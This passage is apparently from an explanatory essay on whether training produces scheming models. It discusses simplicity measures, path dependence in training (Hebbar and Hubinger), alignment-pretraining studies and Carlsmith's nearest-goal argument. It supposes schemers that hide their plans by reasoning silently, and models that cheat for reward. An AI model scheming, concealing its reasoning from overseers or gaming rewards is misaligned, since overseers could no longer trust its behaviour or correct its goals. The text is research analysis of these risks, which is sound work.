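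For goals, the main weakness of this measure is that it can't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal if their outputs in training are identical. If the schemer writes out its plans before answering, its outputs do differ, and the pretrained model may assign that text a low probability. But if it reasons silently, the difference can show up only in its weights or in its behaviour outside training.

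Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the starting point affects how a model behaves after fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how the pretraining data portrayed AI systems, then gave all the models the same further training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Models pretrained on more positive discussion of AI remained more aligned than the baselines. This doesn't show that the models had different goals, but the result is hard to explain with a measure based only on the length of a goal's description.

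### When the route matters

All of these measures score a finished model or compare it with a starting point. They can predict the result of training only if the path training takes doesn't matter much. In their 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger discuss how sensitive models are to the details of their training. They ask whether inductive bias has a "closed form", meaning that we could inspect two possible solutions, for example by counting the connections in each, and tell which one training is more likely to return. Without a closed form, we would have to predict what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns in the next tenth given what it already has, and so on.

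Suppose solution A is 20 bits simpler than solution B. A network can reach A only by first learning feature C, and B only by first learning feature D. If D is useful earlier, 99 runs in 100 might learn it first. Their loss is then already low, so they have little pressure to learn C, and they end at B. We could still say that B has a 99% probability, but we could not discover this by inspecting A and B.

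*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives an example of path dependence in motivations. A model might try a certain way of cheating early in training, get caught a few times and never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. The model's final behaviour then depends on what it happened to try early on. According to the post, such path dependence would make the post's method of prediction much less useful.

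The route training takes may matter more for some properties than for others. A commenter on the path dependence post points out that induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns, form suddenly at about the same stage of training across a range of model sizes and architectures. A network's goal could form just as reliably, or it could depend on chance events like the early cheating.

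Closeness to the starting model allows for some of this, because the starting model carries the effects of earlier training. But two starting models can look alike and still respond differently to the same training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took a language model with about a billion parameters that had trained on 49 billion tokens, and continued pretraining two copies for another 500 million tokens each, one on ordinary web text and the other on safety data. The copies therefore differed in only about 1% of their pretraining data. After the same supervised fine-tuning, they matched on standard tests of instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general capability, but they diverged when given identical further training.

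Carlsmith notes that arguments about the route training takes might not matter, if SGD in effect compares finished models and selects the best kind regardless of which it reaches first. If the route does matter, the argument from simplicity is weaker, but scheming doesn't necessarily become less likely. For that case he discusses another argument, in which training turns a model's current goal into the nearest one that earns high reward. If many goals motivate scheming, one of them may well be the nearest, even if it takes longer to describe than the intended goal. Testing this would require a way to measure distances between goals in a partly trained network.
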